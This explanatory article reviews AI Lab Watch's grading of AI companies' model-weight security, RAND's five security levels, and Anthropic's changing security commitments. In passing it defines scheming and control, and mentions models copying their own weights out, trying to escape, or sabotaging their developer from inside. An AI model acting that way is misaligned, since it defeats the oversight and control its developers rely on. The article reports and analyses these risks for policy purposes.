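# AI Lab Watch's assessments of whether AI companies can protect their model weights

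## The scorecard and how it graded security, 2024–2025

AI Lab Watch was a website and blog where one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, graded the companies that build the most capable AI models on how they were handling the technology's most extreme risks. He maintained it from April 2024 until September 2025. Its main feature was a scorecard, a table of percentage grades with a column for each company and a row for each area of safety. The site also had a page tracking the companies' commitments, and Stein-Perlman wrote longer assessments of individual companies on the blog.

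One row of the scorecard graded security, mainly whether a company could stop outsiders, including foreign governments, from stealing its models. Those grades were the worst on the site. In the last version, Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic scored 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%.

### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, so they hold what the model has learned. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A thief would also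 need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Theft of a model's weights costs the developer money, but the larger worry is misuse. A company that keeps its weights private gives customers access only through its own servers, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can avoid these controls and retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer built in. The potential harm from misuse grew in 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

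A company also cannot recall stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the best models of its time leaking permanently, citing incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024. The size of the files helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed. But a developer cannot keep a commercial model's weights offline, because the model has to serve customers at all hours.

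### RAND's five levels

RAND's report lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing staff, getting a spy hired and breaking in with guns. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each class.

| Level | Attacks a system at this level should usually stop | Who might carry them out |
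|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and better ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups able to mount more than 100 such operations a year |
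| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

Each security level is a bigger step up than the last. SL2 mostly requires doing what good companies already do, everywhere and without gaps. It doesn't cover insiders, people with legitimate access who could steal the weights or be used by someone else to steal them, even though RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the defender must assume that the attacker already works there or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. The defender therefore has to cut the number of people with access and make the rest work through software that returns answers without exposing the weights. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware, for instance by physically limiting how fast data can leave the machine. For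 SL5, RAND wanted eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and any weights not serving customers kept on a network with no outside connection.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary work could take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were much less sure about the top two levels, so any grade against SL5 uses a disputed standard. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already keep everyone out to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

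RAND's authors took no position on which level a particular model needs. Stein-Perlman did.

### The first scorecard and its critics

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, describing it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". He collected actions that AI companies should take, turned them into criteria, and used public information to check each company against them. The criteria fell under headings such as deployment, risk assessment, training, security and internal governance. Some were quite specific, such as whistleblower policies, which apparently made up 30% of the governance grade.

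Stein-Perlman openly acknowledged how provisional the scorecard was. He had originally planned for the site to attract public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded that it wouldn't, and he published it largely to find out whether to continue. The scorecard had only one grader, and he told one commenter that a version built for attention would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring, ideally by a set process.

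Within two days, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the security grades suspicious and said they even looked backward, so they evidently favoured the younger companies. He argued that Google and the other large technology companies have spent many years learning to defend the cloud services on which other businesses store their secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI were startups, he added, and a startup cannot build that kind of security quickly.

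Stein-Perlman replied that he shared the impression that Google's security was better, but that it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security "with objective criteria based on public information". The site carried disclaimers to that effect in several places, and he asked for better criteria. Hendrycks gave one example, that Google used YubiKeys (small physical devices that employees need to log in) and other companies did not do so reliably, but he was not sure what a good checklist would look like.

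This was a serious concession, because the grader and his critic agreed on which company was safer and the method could not produce that answer.

Still, Hendrycks's point holds better at the lower end of RAND's scale than at the top. RAND lists hardware login keys among the measures for SL2. It also names Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Intruders at Google had been able to alter source code, according to a 2010 press account that RAND cites, and a hacking group stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. Long experience probably does put a company ahead of a startup, but that doesn't mean the company could hold off a determined state.

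Some readers thought it unfair to mark a company down for lacking deployment safeguards that its current, fairly harmless models did not need. Stein-Perlman was open to giving credit for a good plan and a demonstrated ability to carry it out. Another commenter replied that this "shouldn't count for security" and that a company should have to show that its weights were actually secure. The commenter could not think of a fully convincing demonstration, but suggested inviting well-funded professional attackers to try to break into a server running a model as a partial test.

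Refusing to give credit for promises is a reasonable standard, since it is easy to promise future security. But very little public evidence could meet it, and companies have a decent reason not to publish more, because a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. This leaves an outside grader with almost nothing to assess.

### The 2025 version

In early 2025, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote in a set of notes on what the companies were doing about security that "nobody is prepared; nobody is trying to be prepared". He listed security and control as the two most important things for a relatively responsible company to work on. Control means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its developer.

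On 26 May 2025 a new scorecard replaced the old one, with its content redone from scratch. Readers could click on any company, category or cell for details. Stein-Perlman (2025) introduced it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he warned, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that they help readers see where to look in what would otherwise be a lot of prose. Anders Lindström called it silly to attach percentages to guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered him.

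According to the homepage, each category contained criteria, and both the categories and the criteria were weighted. Stein-Perlman based the weights on how important an item currently was for safety and how much signal the criteria gave. He called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." A vital category could still get a modest weight if public information revealed little about it, which may be why security counted for only 12% of the total even though he ranked it so high elsewhere.

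Stein-Perlman set a very high bar in the category "Prep for extreme security", writing that companies should prepare to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". That is almost word for word RAND's definition of SL5. Including code made the task even harder. RAND had chosen to cover only weights, partly because other parts of an AI system are smaller, more people need to see them, and an engineer can memorize some of them.

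The deadline was "by the time AI massively boosts R&D". A model that could do much of the work of AI research would be very valuable to a rival state, which could steal it and use it to develop its successors. AI had not reached that point by mid-2025, so the category graded preparation. A zero meant that Stein-Perlman had found nothing in public worth crediting as a step toward SL5, not that an amateur could steal the company's weights.

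Grading preparation makes sense if RAND's timescales are right. A company that starts work on SL5 only when it needs SL5 will be years late, and RAND advised organisations that must move up several levels quickly to begin the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones. This approach conflicts with the view of the commenter who wanted the scorecard to count only demonstrations, but no company could reach SL5, so plans and early work were all that any of them could have offered.

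The scores below come from AI Lab Watch (2025), as the scorecard stood on 13 July.

| Category (weight) | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
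| Misuse prevention (12%) | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Prep for extreme security (12%)** | **3%** | **5%** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** |
| Risk information sharing (8%) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning (6%) | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

("Scheming" here means an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims while working to get around their controls.)

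Anthropic ranked first with an overall score of 27%, of which security contributed about a third of a point. Safety research, where it scored 68%, contributed about nine and a half points, and risk assessment contributed nearly twelve. With a zero for security, Anthropic's overall score would still have rounded to 27%, while full marks would have raised it to 39%. OpenAI came third with a zero for security. Readers could learn from the overall scores which companies published research and tested models for dangerous abilities, but almost nothing about whose weights were safe.

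DeepMind scored 5% and Anthropic 3%, which puts Google's company ahead, as Hendrycks had said it should be. But a two-point lead is small when the scores are judgement calls, and Microsoft got zero despite having the same sort of experience that Hendrycks credited to Google. The row is informative mainly because all seven scores are so low. With SL5 as the standard, it matters little whether DeepMind deserved 5% or 10%.

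In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site but might return to it or hand it to someone else. Some of the grades for risk assessment, misuse and safety research had changed slightly since July, but the security grades had not.

### What academics found with a different test

AI Lab Watch's grades relied on one person's judgement, but a group of academics graded weight security in the same period by a much more formal procedure. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations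 of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.

Three of the indicators concerned weights:

- whether the company documents cybersecurity practices for its model weights
- whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats
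- whether it limits access to the weights to staff who need it

The average score on this commitment was 17%, the lowest of the eight. Eleven companies got zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two indicators out of three. (At one point the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. With eleven zeros and nobody above two out of three, the average could not exceed 21%.)

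Wang and colleagues noted that a company scoring zero may still be protecting its weights. The companies had promised to protect them but had not promised to publish how, and they may have good security reasons for not disclosing this. The researchers also accepted that a zero for guarding weights is a little unfair to some signatories, which barely develop models. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators from public documents, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping attackers much.

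Their results also reproduce the oddity that Hendrycks had complained about. Google was neither in the top three nor among the companies that met no indicators, so it must have met exactly one, fewer than Anthropic or OpenAI. This was probably because Google had published less about how it protected its weights, since Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman both believed its protection was better than theirs. The two scorecards had different authors and rules, but both relied on public information and so could not give credit for unpublished security measures.

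Most of the disagreement between the two assessments comes from their different standards. Microsoft and OpenAI scored 66.7% with Wang and colleagues and zero with Stein-Perlman. They scored in the academic study by stating that they had built a secure research environment and controlled access to it. On RAND's scale, basic access control starts at SL1 and an insider threat programme at SL3. A company that met all three of the study's indicators could therefore still have been two levels short of Stein-Perlman's standard. None of the 16 companies met all three, and only Anthropic disclosed any insider risk programme.

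## How Anthropic's security promises changed, 2024 to May 2025

AI Lab Watch did not use its page of company commitments in the scorecard, but Stein-Perlman thought it was the best of the site's reference pages. He explained what he wanted from a commitment in the post announcing the page.

He wrote that when a company finds something worth doing for safety, it should generally announce that it is doing it and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Announcing it makes the company more likely to follow through, lets it take credit and may prompt other companies to do the same. Companies should also sometimes explain their plans for various situations, while keeping those plans distinct from binding promises.

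Disagreement about how dangerous AI will become need not get in the way, because a company can make a promise that takes effect only if a particular warning sign appears. Stein-Perlman handled competition similarly. Some precautions would be good if every leading company took them, but costly and ineffective for one company acting alone. In those cases he wanted a company to commit on condition that it got assurance that all the others would act too, and to explain how they could give that assurance. (In 2026 Anthropic itself argued that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.)

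He also listed good commitments that no company had made, including a commitment to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape and any concrete commitment about using outside auditors.

### Three versions of one standard

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen protections for any model that reached a capability threshold. The protections come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match those of RAND's security levels. Until May 2025, Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2, which required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. The next tier, ASL-3, had a stricter security standard.

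When Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it called the policy a framework that "will evolve over time". It rewrote the policy in October 2024 and amended it in March and May 2025. The March update did not change the ASL-3 security standard, so there are three texts to compare: the original, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as it stood on 14 May.

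| | September 2023 | October 2024 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Harden security against non-state attackers, with "some defense" against states | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Same |
| States | Some defence, extent unspecified | Covers broad, untargeted campaigns but not programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Same |
| Criminals and other non-state groups | No exceptions | Leaves out about ten groups with state-level resources | Same |
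| Insiders | A hardened insider threat programme with multi-party controls | Covers "most insider risk" but not "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out state-compromised insiders, and anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights |
| Access to weights | Indirect, through managed interfaces, without direct downloads | Minimal and monitored, details left open | Same |
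| Staffing | "Funding for substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees | Same |
| Checks | A dedicated in-house team that attacks the company's own systems | Plans for audits, including independent tests by outside experts | Same |

The 2023 text mostly specified methods. Besides the items above, it called for sweeping the premises for intrusions, limiting the number of queries per set of login credentials, and setting up honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an attacker who touches them. The 2024 text mostly specified results instead, and Anthropic's changelog described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Anthropic said this would let it adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks.

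In 2023, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report on protecting weights was out. RAND published the report in late May 2024, but the list never appeared, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in the discussion under his post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). Alongside the October rewrite, Anthropic did describe 17 groups of planned security controls, which are still on the policy's version history page, Anthropic (2026). They include fake model weights as bait, sweeps of the premises, and a rule that nobody can access weights without a colleague's approval. Much of the detail from 2023 is there, but it is labeled "non-binding". In Stein-Perlman's terms, Anthropic had moved these measures from promises to plans. He did not much mind, writing that a company that won't make specific commitments should still share its plans, and that these tentatively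 looked good.

The rewrite also changed what would trigger the standard. The first policy required ASL-3 protection for a model that could do enough of the work needed to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic now believed that this ability, at the level it had originally set, didn't call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. Two thresholds still required ASL-3 security. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was a set of AI research abilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

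### Security themes and the LeCun test

Stein-Perlman's first complaint about the new security standard was that it was too vague, closer to "talking about security themes" than to a commitment to do a particular thing if a model gained a particular capability. He was right, but the 2023 text was vague too. Anthropic had introduced the list in that text as "security themes", and most of the items described what companies "should" do without saying how anyone could check that they had done it. A commenter in the same thread, who went through the changes one at a time, judged that the security standard had not become weaker, though both versions were quite vague.

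Stein-Perlman also noticed that the old policy used the term "containment" and the new one only "security". Containment covers both theft by outsiders and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The new policy left out the second possibility, apart from a brief note that autonomous replication might deserve attention. He added that the old policy hadn't really dealt with self-copying at ASL-3 either, so the immediate loss was small. The omission mattered more for later tiers, where models would be more capable of trying to copy themselves out.

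His broader objection was that the policy failed what he called the LeCun test. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, had proposed the test in *The Checklist* (2024). It is named after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk from AI. A policy passes if it would make another company that adopted it behave safely, even with someone in charge who thinks the whole worry is nonsense. If the policy is vague, that person could decide that almost anything is good enough.

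Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that Anthropic had dropped some specifics, but he thought the new standard was less vague on the most important points. It listed which groups of attackers Anthropic had to stop and which it didn't, while the old text had said little more than "non-state attackers". It was also clearer about how Anthropic should identify the threats it faced and check its defences. Greenblatt still thought the policy would fail the LeCun test because its guidance on auditing was not precise enough.

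The comparison above supports his claim that the 2024 version is clearer, but Anthropic also promised less in it. In 2023 the company had committed to at least some defence against states, while in 2024 it expressly excluded any state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Greenblatt's reply changed Stein-Perlman's mind. He edited his comment to say he wished strong, specific commitments were best, but nobody yet knew which security measures would matter most, so committing companies to particular ones would waste resources. He now favored broader commitments and said strong versions of them would need outside auditing.

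This is a sensible position, but it depends almost entirely on who decides that the company has met its goal. An outsider could in principle check whether Anthropic had banned direct downloads of weights, but whether the company is "highly protected" is a matter of judgement. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make that judgement. Before going ahead, they share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to provide independent oversight.

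### Could anyone have audited it?

Stein-Perlman had suggested strong third-party auditing in his post. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party that could currently do it, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had said this was not its role. He said that, for the moment, third-party audit felt to him like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". Anthropic had committed to seeking outside experts' feedback and was funding new evaluators.

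Stein-Perlman answered that METR had said something different in the post the employee cited. METR was keen to try auditing, but it had done its earlier work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. He said Anthropic could give METR better access before releasing a model and let it publish its findings. He wasn't sure this would turn out well, only that Anthropic could be trying much harder. Audits could also cover security, not just models' abilities.

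METR staff then joined in and conceded part of the employee's case. METR had limited capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations to every leading company at short notice. It also didn't want the public to think it officially oversaw the companies. But the staff thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. METR could do several useful things with less labour, such as reviewing a draft policy or placing an employee inside a company to observe. They said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but had nobody to provide it.

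METR's evidence is strong on access, because METR was describing its own dealings with the companies. It is weaker on security, because METR specialises in testing models, not breaking into networks. Plenty of other firms do test networks, and in its new standard Anthropic already anticipated independent tests by well-known experts. But it had not promised to let the testers tell the public what they found. The policy did provide for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures.

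According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), outside auditors examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. The report does not include those suggestions.

### The charge that Stein-Perlman withdrew

In the same October post, Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own threshold for autonomy, an accusation that proved to be wrong. Under the 2023 policy, a model would need ASL-3 protection if it succeeded on more than 50% of certain tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's report on its 2024 tests of Claude 3 Opus treated a 50% score as a "yellow line", a warning mark meant to sit safely below the real threshold. Stein-Perlman wrote that he would call this a lie, except that the Anthropic people he had explained it to seemed genuinely not to understand.

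An Anthropic employee disputed this, and another commenter checked the documents. The threshold in the policy referred to a broad class of tasks, while the yellow line referred to five particular ones, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman replied "Mea culpa", marked the criticism as wrong in his post, and later said he thought he had corrected it everywhere he had made it publicly.

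The commenter still thought the yellow line was a poor one. If the five tasks are a fair sample of the class, a model that would pass exactly half of the class has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five. It could therefore be at the real threshold and still stay under the yellow line. Anthropic may have offset this by counting a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries.

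### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard excluded insiders who were either highly sophisticated or compromised by a state. The October version had excluded only insiders who were both.

Anthropic also defined "sophisticated" unusually, by a person's access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic". The only insiders the standard still covered were basic ones, who have the least opportunity to steal the weights.

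Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for the first time.

Anthropic explained the amendment in the changelog. With weapons, it was worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, and said relatively few employees were in a position to steal a model anyway. With a model that could automate an entry-level researcher's work, it said the danger generally didn't depend on theft. It was more worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside.

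Greenblatt disputed both arguments the day after the ASL-3 announcement. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely and reach people who wanted weapons. He also argued that a model that could replace junior researchers might speed up AI research considerably, which would make it dangerous in the hands of a less careful developer. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's view on weapons but much less for its view on research.

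Greenblatt's stronger argument was that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the point where ASL-4 takes over. For AI research, Anthropic had set that point at two years of normal growth in the best model's effective computing power within a single year. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) Anthropic put normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Greenblatt estimated that AI might be speeding up AI research about fivefold before Anthropic had to protect its models from states. Leaving insiders out of the ASL-3 standard looks more reasonable for Claude Opus 4 than for a model just below the ASL-4 threshold.

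Anthropic said the exclusion covered a relatively small number of people, but nobody outside the company knew how many. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had not explained "systems that process model weights", and guessed that the phrase might cover a high fraction of the technical staff. If so, the exclusion would also weaken the promise to stop criminals, since a common way to steal from a company is to hack an employee and use that person's access.

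Anthropic described better controls than the footnote alone would suggest. An employee who wanted access to weights had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired after a limited time. This makes theft harder for a lone insider, or for a hacker using one employee's account. Anthropic had also begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. It said in its announcement that it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", although its policy no longer required it to have defences that worked against them.

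Anthropic had also narrowly met its staffing requirement. In May 2024 it said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the proportion to grow. A year later it reported 5.2%, just above the bottom of the required range. The company was growing quickly, so the number of people working in those areas may still have increased.

### Had Anthropic failed the old standard?

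Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because the company could not meet it, and asked why else it would weaken the rule days before having to comply. If Anthropic's security fell short of the October standard when it found that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3, the company could have been in breach of its own policy until 14 May. Stein-Perlman also inferred that Anthropic had been unable to meet the standard as written.

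In its version history, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision". It defended such changes more generally when the journalist Garrison Lovely asked about a different promise, its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) reported that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

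This process also applied to the insider amendment, and Anthropic published both the change and its reasons for making it. The process shows that the change was authorised, but not why Anthropic made it when it did. A board can properly approve a change that a company needs because it is about to miss a deadline.

The inference remains unproven. Greenblatt himself offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, if they gave the same assurance. Anthropic might instead have found a problem in a late security review and contained it until the rule changed. It might also have decided only after 14 May that the model needed ASL-3, in which case the old standard never applied to the model, though Greenblatt hoped the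 company had not left the decision so late.

Anthropic described the new protections as a precaution because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. But its policy required ASL-3 protections whenever it could not rule out that a model needed them, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met the requirement on time, because they had neither the date on which it reached that conclusion nor a description of how it was protecting the weights that day.

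Greenblatt did not think a short period of weaker security for this model was a big deal. He praised Anthropic for publishing its changes and said that other companies had worse security commitments. But he worried that the public had to take Anthropic's word that it was complying, and would still have to when the models were far more dangerous.

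## Verdicts on each company's security plans, mid-2025

In the summer of 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote two posts comparing what the leading companies said about protecting their weights. *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* was about the security that much more powerful models would need. It appeared on the AI Lab Watch blog some time between 22 May, when Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, and late July. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published on 27 August, also assessed the companies' security for the models they were already selling. He used a lower standard for those models, so a company could have good enough security for 2025 and still have no adequate plan for more powerful models.

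### The argument for SL5

The first post is about AI that would help an AI company as much as having its employees work ten times faster. Stein-Perlman estimated that this would only about triple the pace of AI progress, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. Still, a rival that stole the weights would immediately get the same boost.

He thought this would make it very hard for the developer to be careful. A company with a secure lead can use some of it to work on safety, but if a rival is running the same model, any delay may let the rival pull ahead. He also thought the geopolitical situation would be worse if the United States did not have a solid lead.

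He wanted SL5 because the likely thieves in this scenario are the strongest states. Brass, commenting on someone else's plan for the rapid arrival of powerful AI, wrote that if companies only reach SL4, we should expect the most capable states to steal the weights once they make it a top priority. This follows almost directly from RAND's definitions of the security levels.

Stein-Perlman did not think companies needed SL5 yet. But he thought getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so a company could not wait until the need was obvious. SL5 would also slow research, and a company that adopted it alone would lose ground to its competitors. He concluded that the companies weren't planning to adopt it and that strong security would require coordination. In August he wrote that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because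 less safe companies would then rush it.

He wanted each company to be able to turn on SL5 quickly. He expected AI to greatly speed up some security work before SL5 became necessary, so he suggested that companies start with the work AI wouldn't help with much. He also wanted them to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it.

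His figures for time and cost were rough. He wrote that he didn't know the details and was passing on impressions from conversations with security people. Others had similarly rough numbers. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked part-time on security at Anthropic until 2022, cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research could take five years, and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, 2024). He thought companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

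In *Security*, a talk on 30 May, Lisa Thiergart (2025) described an attempt to close that gap. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the companies needed it within one or two years and would have to work with the government to reach it.

### What the companies promised

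Stein-Perlman considered SL3 the appropriate standard for the models of 2025. He worried that criminals might steal the weights of a model that could help extremists make biological weapons, and that the weights would then spread. SL3 would not remove the danger, because a state could still steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. He noted that the companies avoided discussing this possibility.

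Four companies had said their models might have dangerous biological abilities. The table shows what the two posts report from those companies' documents.

| Company | Claim about current security | Strongest security planned | AI research ability that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Protection against states (ASL-4), details not yet defined | Dramatically accelerating AI progress |
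| Google DeepMind | SL2 | About SL4, as a recommendation | Fully automating AI research at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | A "Critical" standard, not yet defined | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months |
| xAI | Secure against "a motivated non-state actor" | None | None |

Stein-Perlman summarised the companies' plans for powerful AI as "just SL3-4 security", which describes DeepMind's plan well but the others less so. OpenAI's existing standard sounded to him like SL2 or slightly better. In a footnote, he made an exception for Anthropic, which said it would eventually go beyond SL4.

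When a security level takes effect matters as much as how strong it is. Anthropic promised to be ready for attacks by states once AI doubled the usual pace of progress, while Stein-Perlman thought this necessary once AI tripled it. If the two measures are roughly comparable, Anthropic's commitment would take effect slightly before his threshold. OpenAI might not have to apply its strongest standard until progress was five times faster, and DeepMind recommended SL4 only once people were basically out of the research process. OpenAI and DeepMind could therefore follow their frameworks exactly and still have weaker protection for the AI he was worried about.

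### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, as its framework recommended. It offered no justification, but Stein-Perlman found the claim "totally credible". However, he didn't think SL2 was enough to keep a model with dangerous biological abilities away from criminals. He also saw no details that would make the higher levels credible, and no way for outsiders to hold DeepMind to them.

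AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's plans harder to judge. It wrote that the "High" security standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers reasonable themes but doesn't specify which attackers it is meant to stop. OpenAI does promise to summarise audit findings publicly from time to time, but AI Lab Watch called this fuzzy and said the company had ignored similar commitments before.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and said that the model might have High capability in biology, so the framework now required OpenAI to have High security. Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) found one "vacuous" paragraph on security in OpenAI's report on the model, and no clear statement that the company had met the standard. He thought even a clear statement would have been "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" because the standard was so vague. A month later he guessed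 that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2, but he had little information to base this on.

That July post also introduced AI Safety Claims Analysis, a second website he was building as a reference for professionals. The site covered how companies test for dangerous abilities and what they plan to do when they find them. By late August it had its own small scorecard, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #132 Part 2* that "everyone does terribly" on it.

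Anthropic came out best on current security. Stein-Perlman wrote that protection against criminal groups and corporate spies would be adequate for the company's current models, but he doubted that Anthropic had it, because the standard excluded so many insiders and many attackers can hack an insider.

Anthropic was also the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. He thought this sounded great but, without more of a plan, was no more credible than "trust us".

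Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. If reaching SL5 takes at least two years, Anthropic needed to be well into the work by mid-2025. Stein-Perlman wrote that it "totally doesn't seem to be on track", but in the same sentence he called its security planning opaque. He had good grounds for saying that Anthropic had shown no plan, but he could only guess whether it had one.

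### xAI

Around 20 August 2025, xAI published a safety framework in which it stated that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. That is roughly an SL3 claim, and more than Google claimed for itself. Stein-Perlman called the claim "very implausible".

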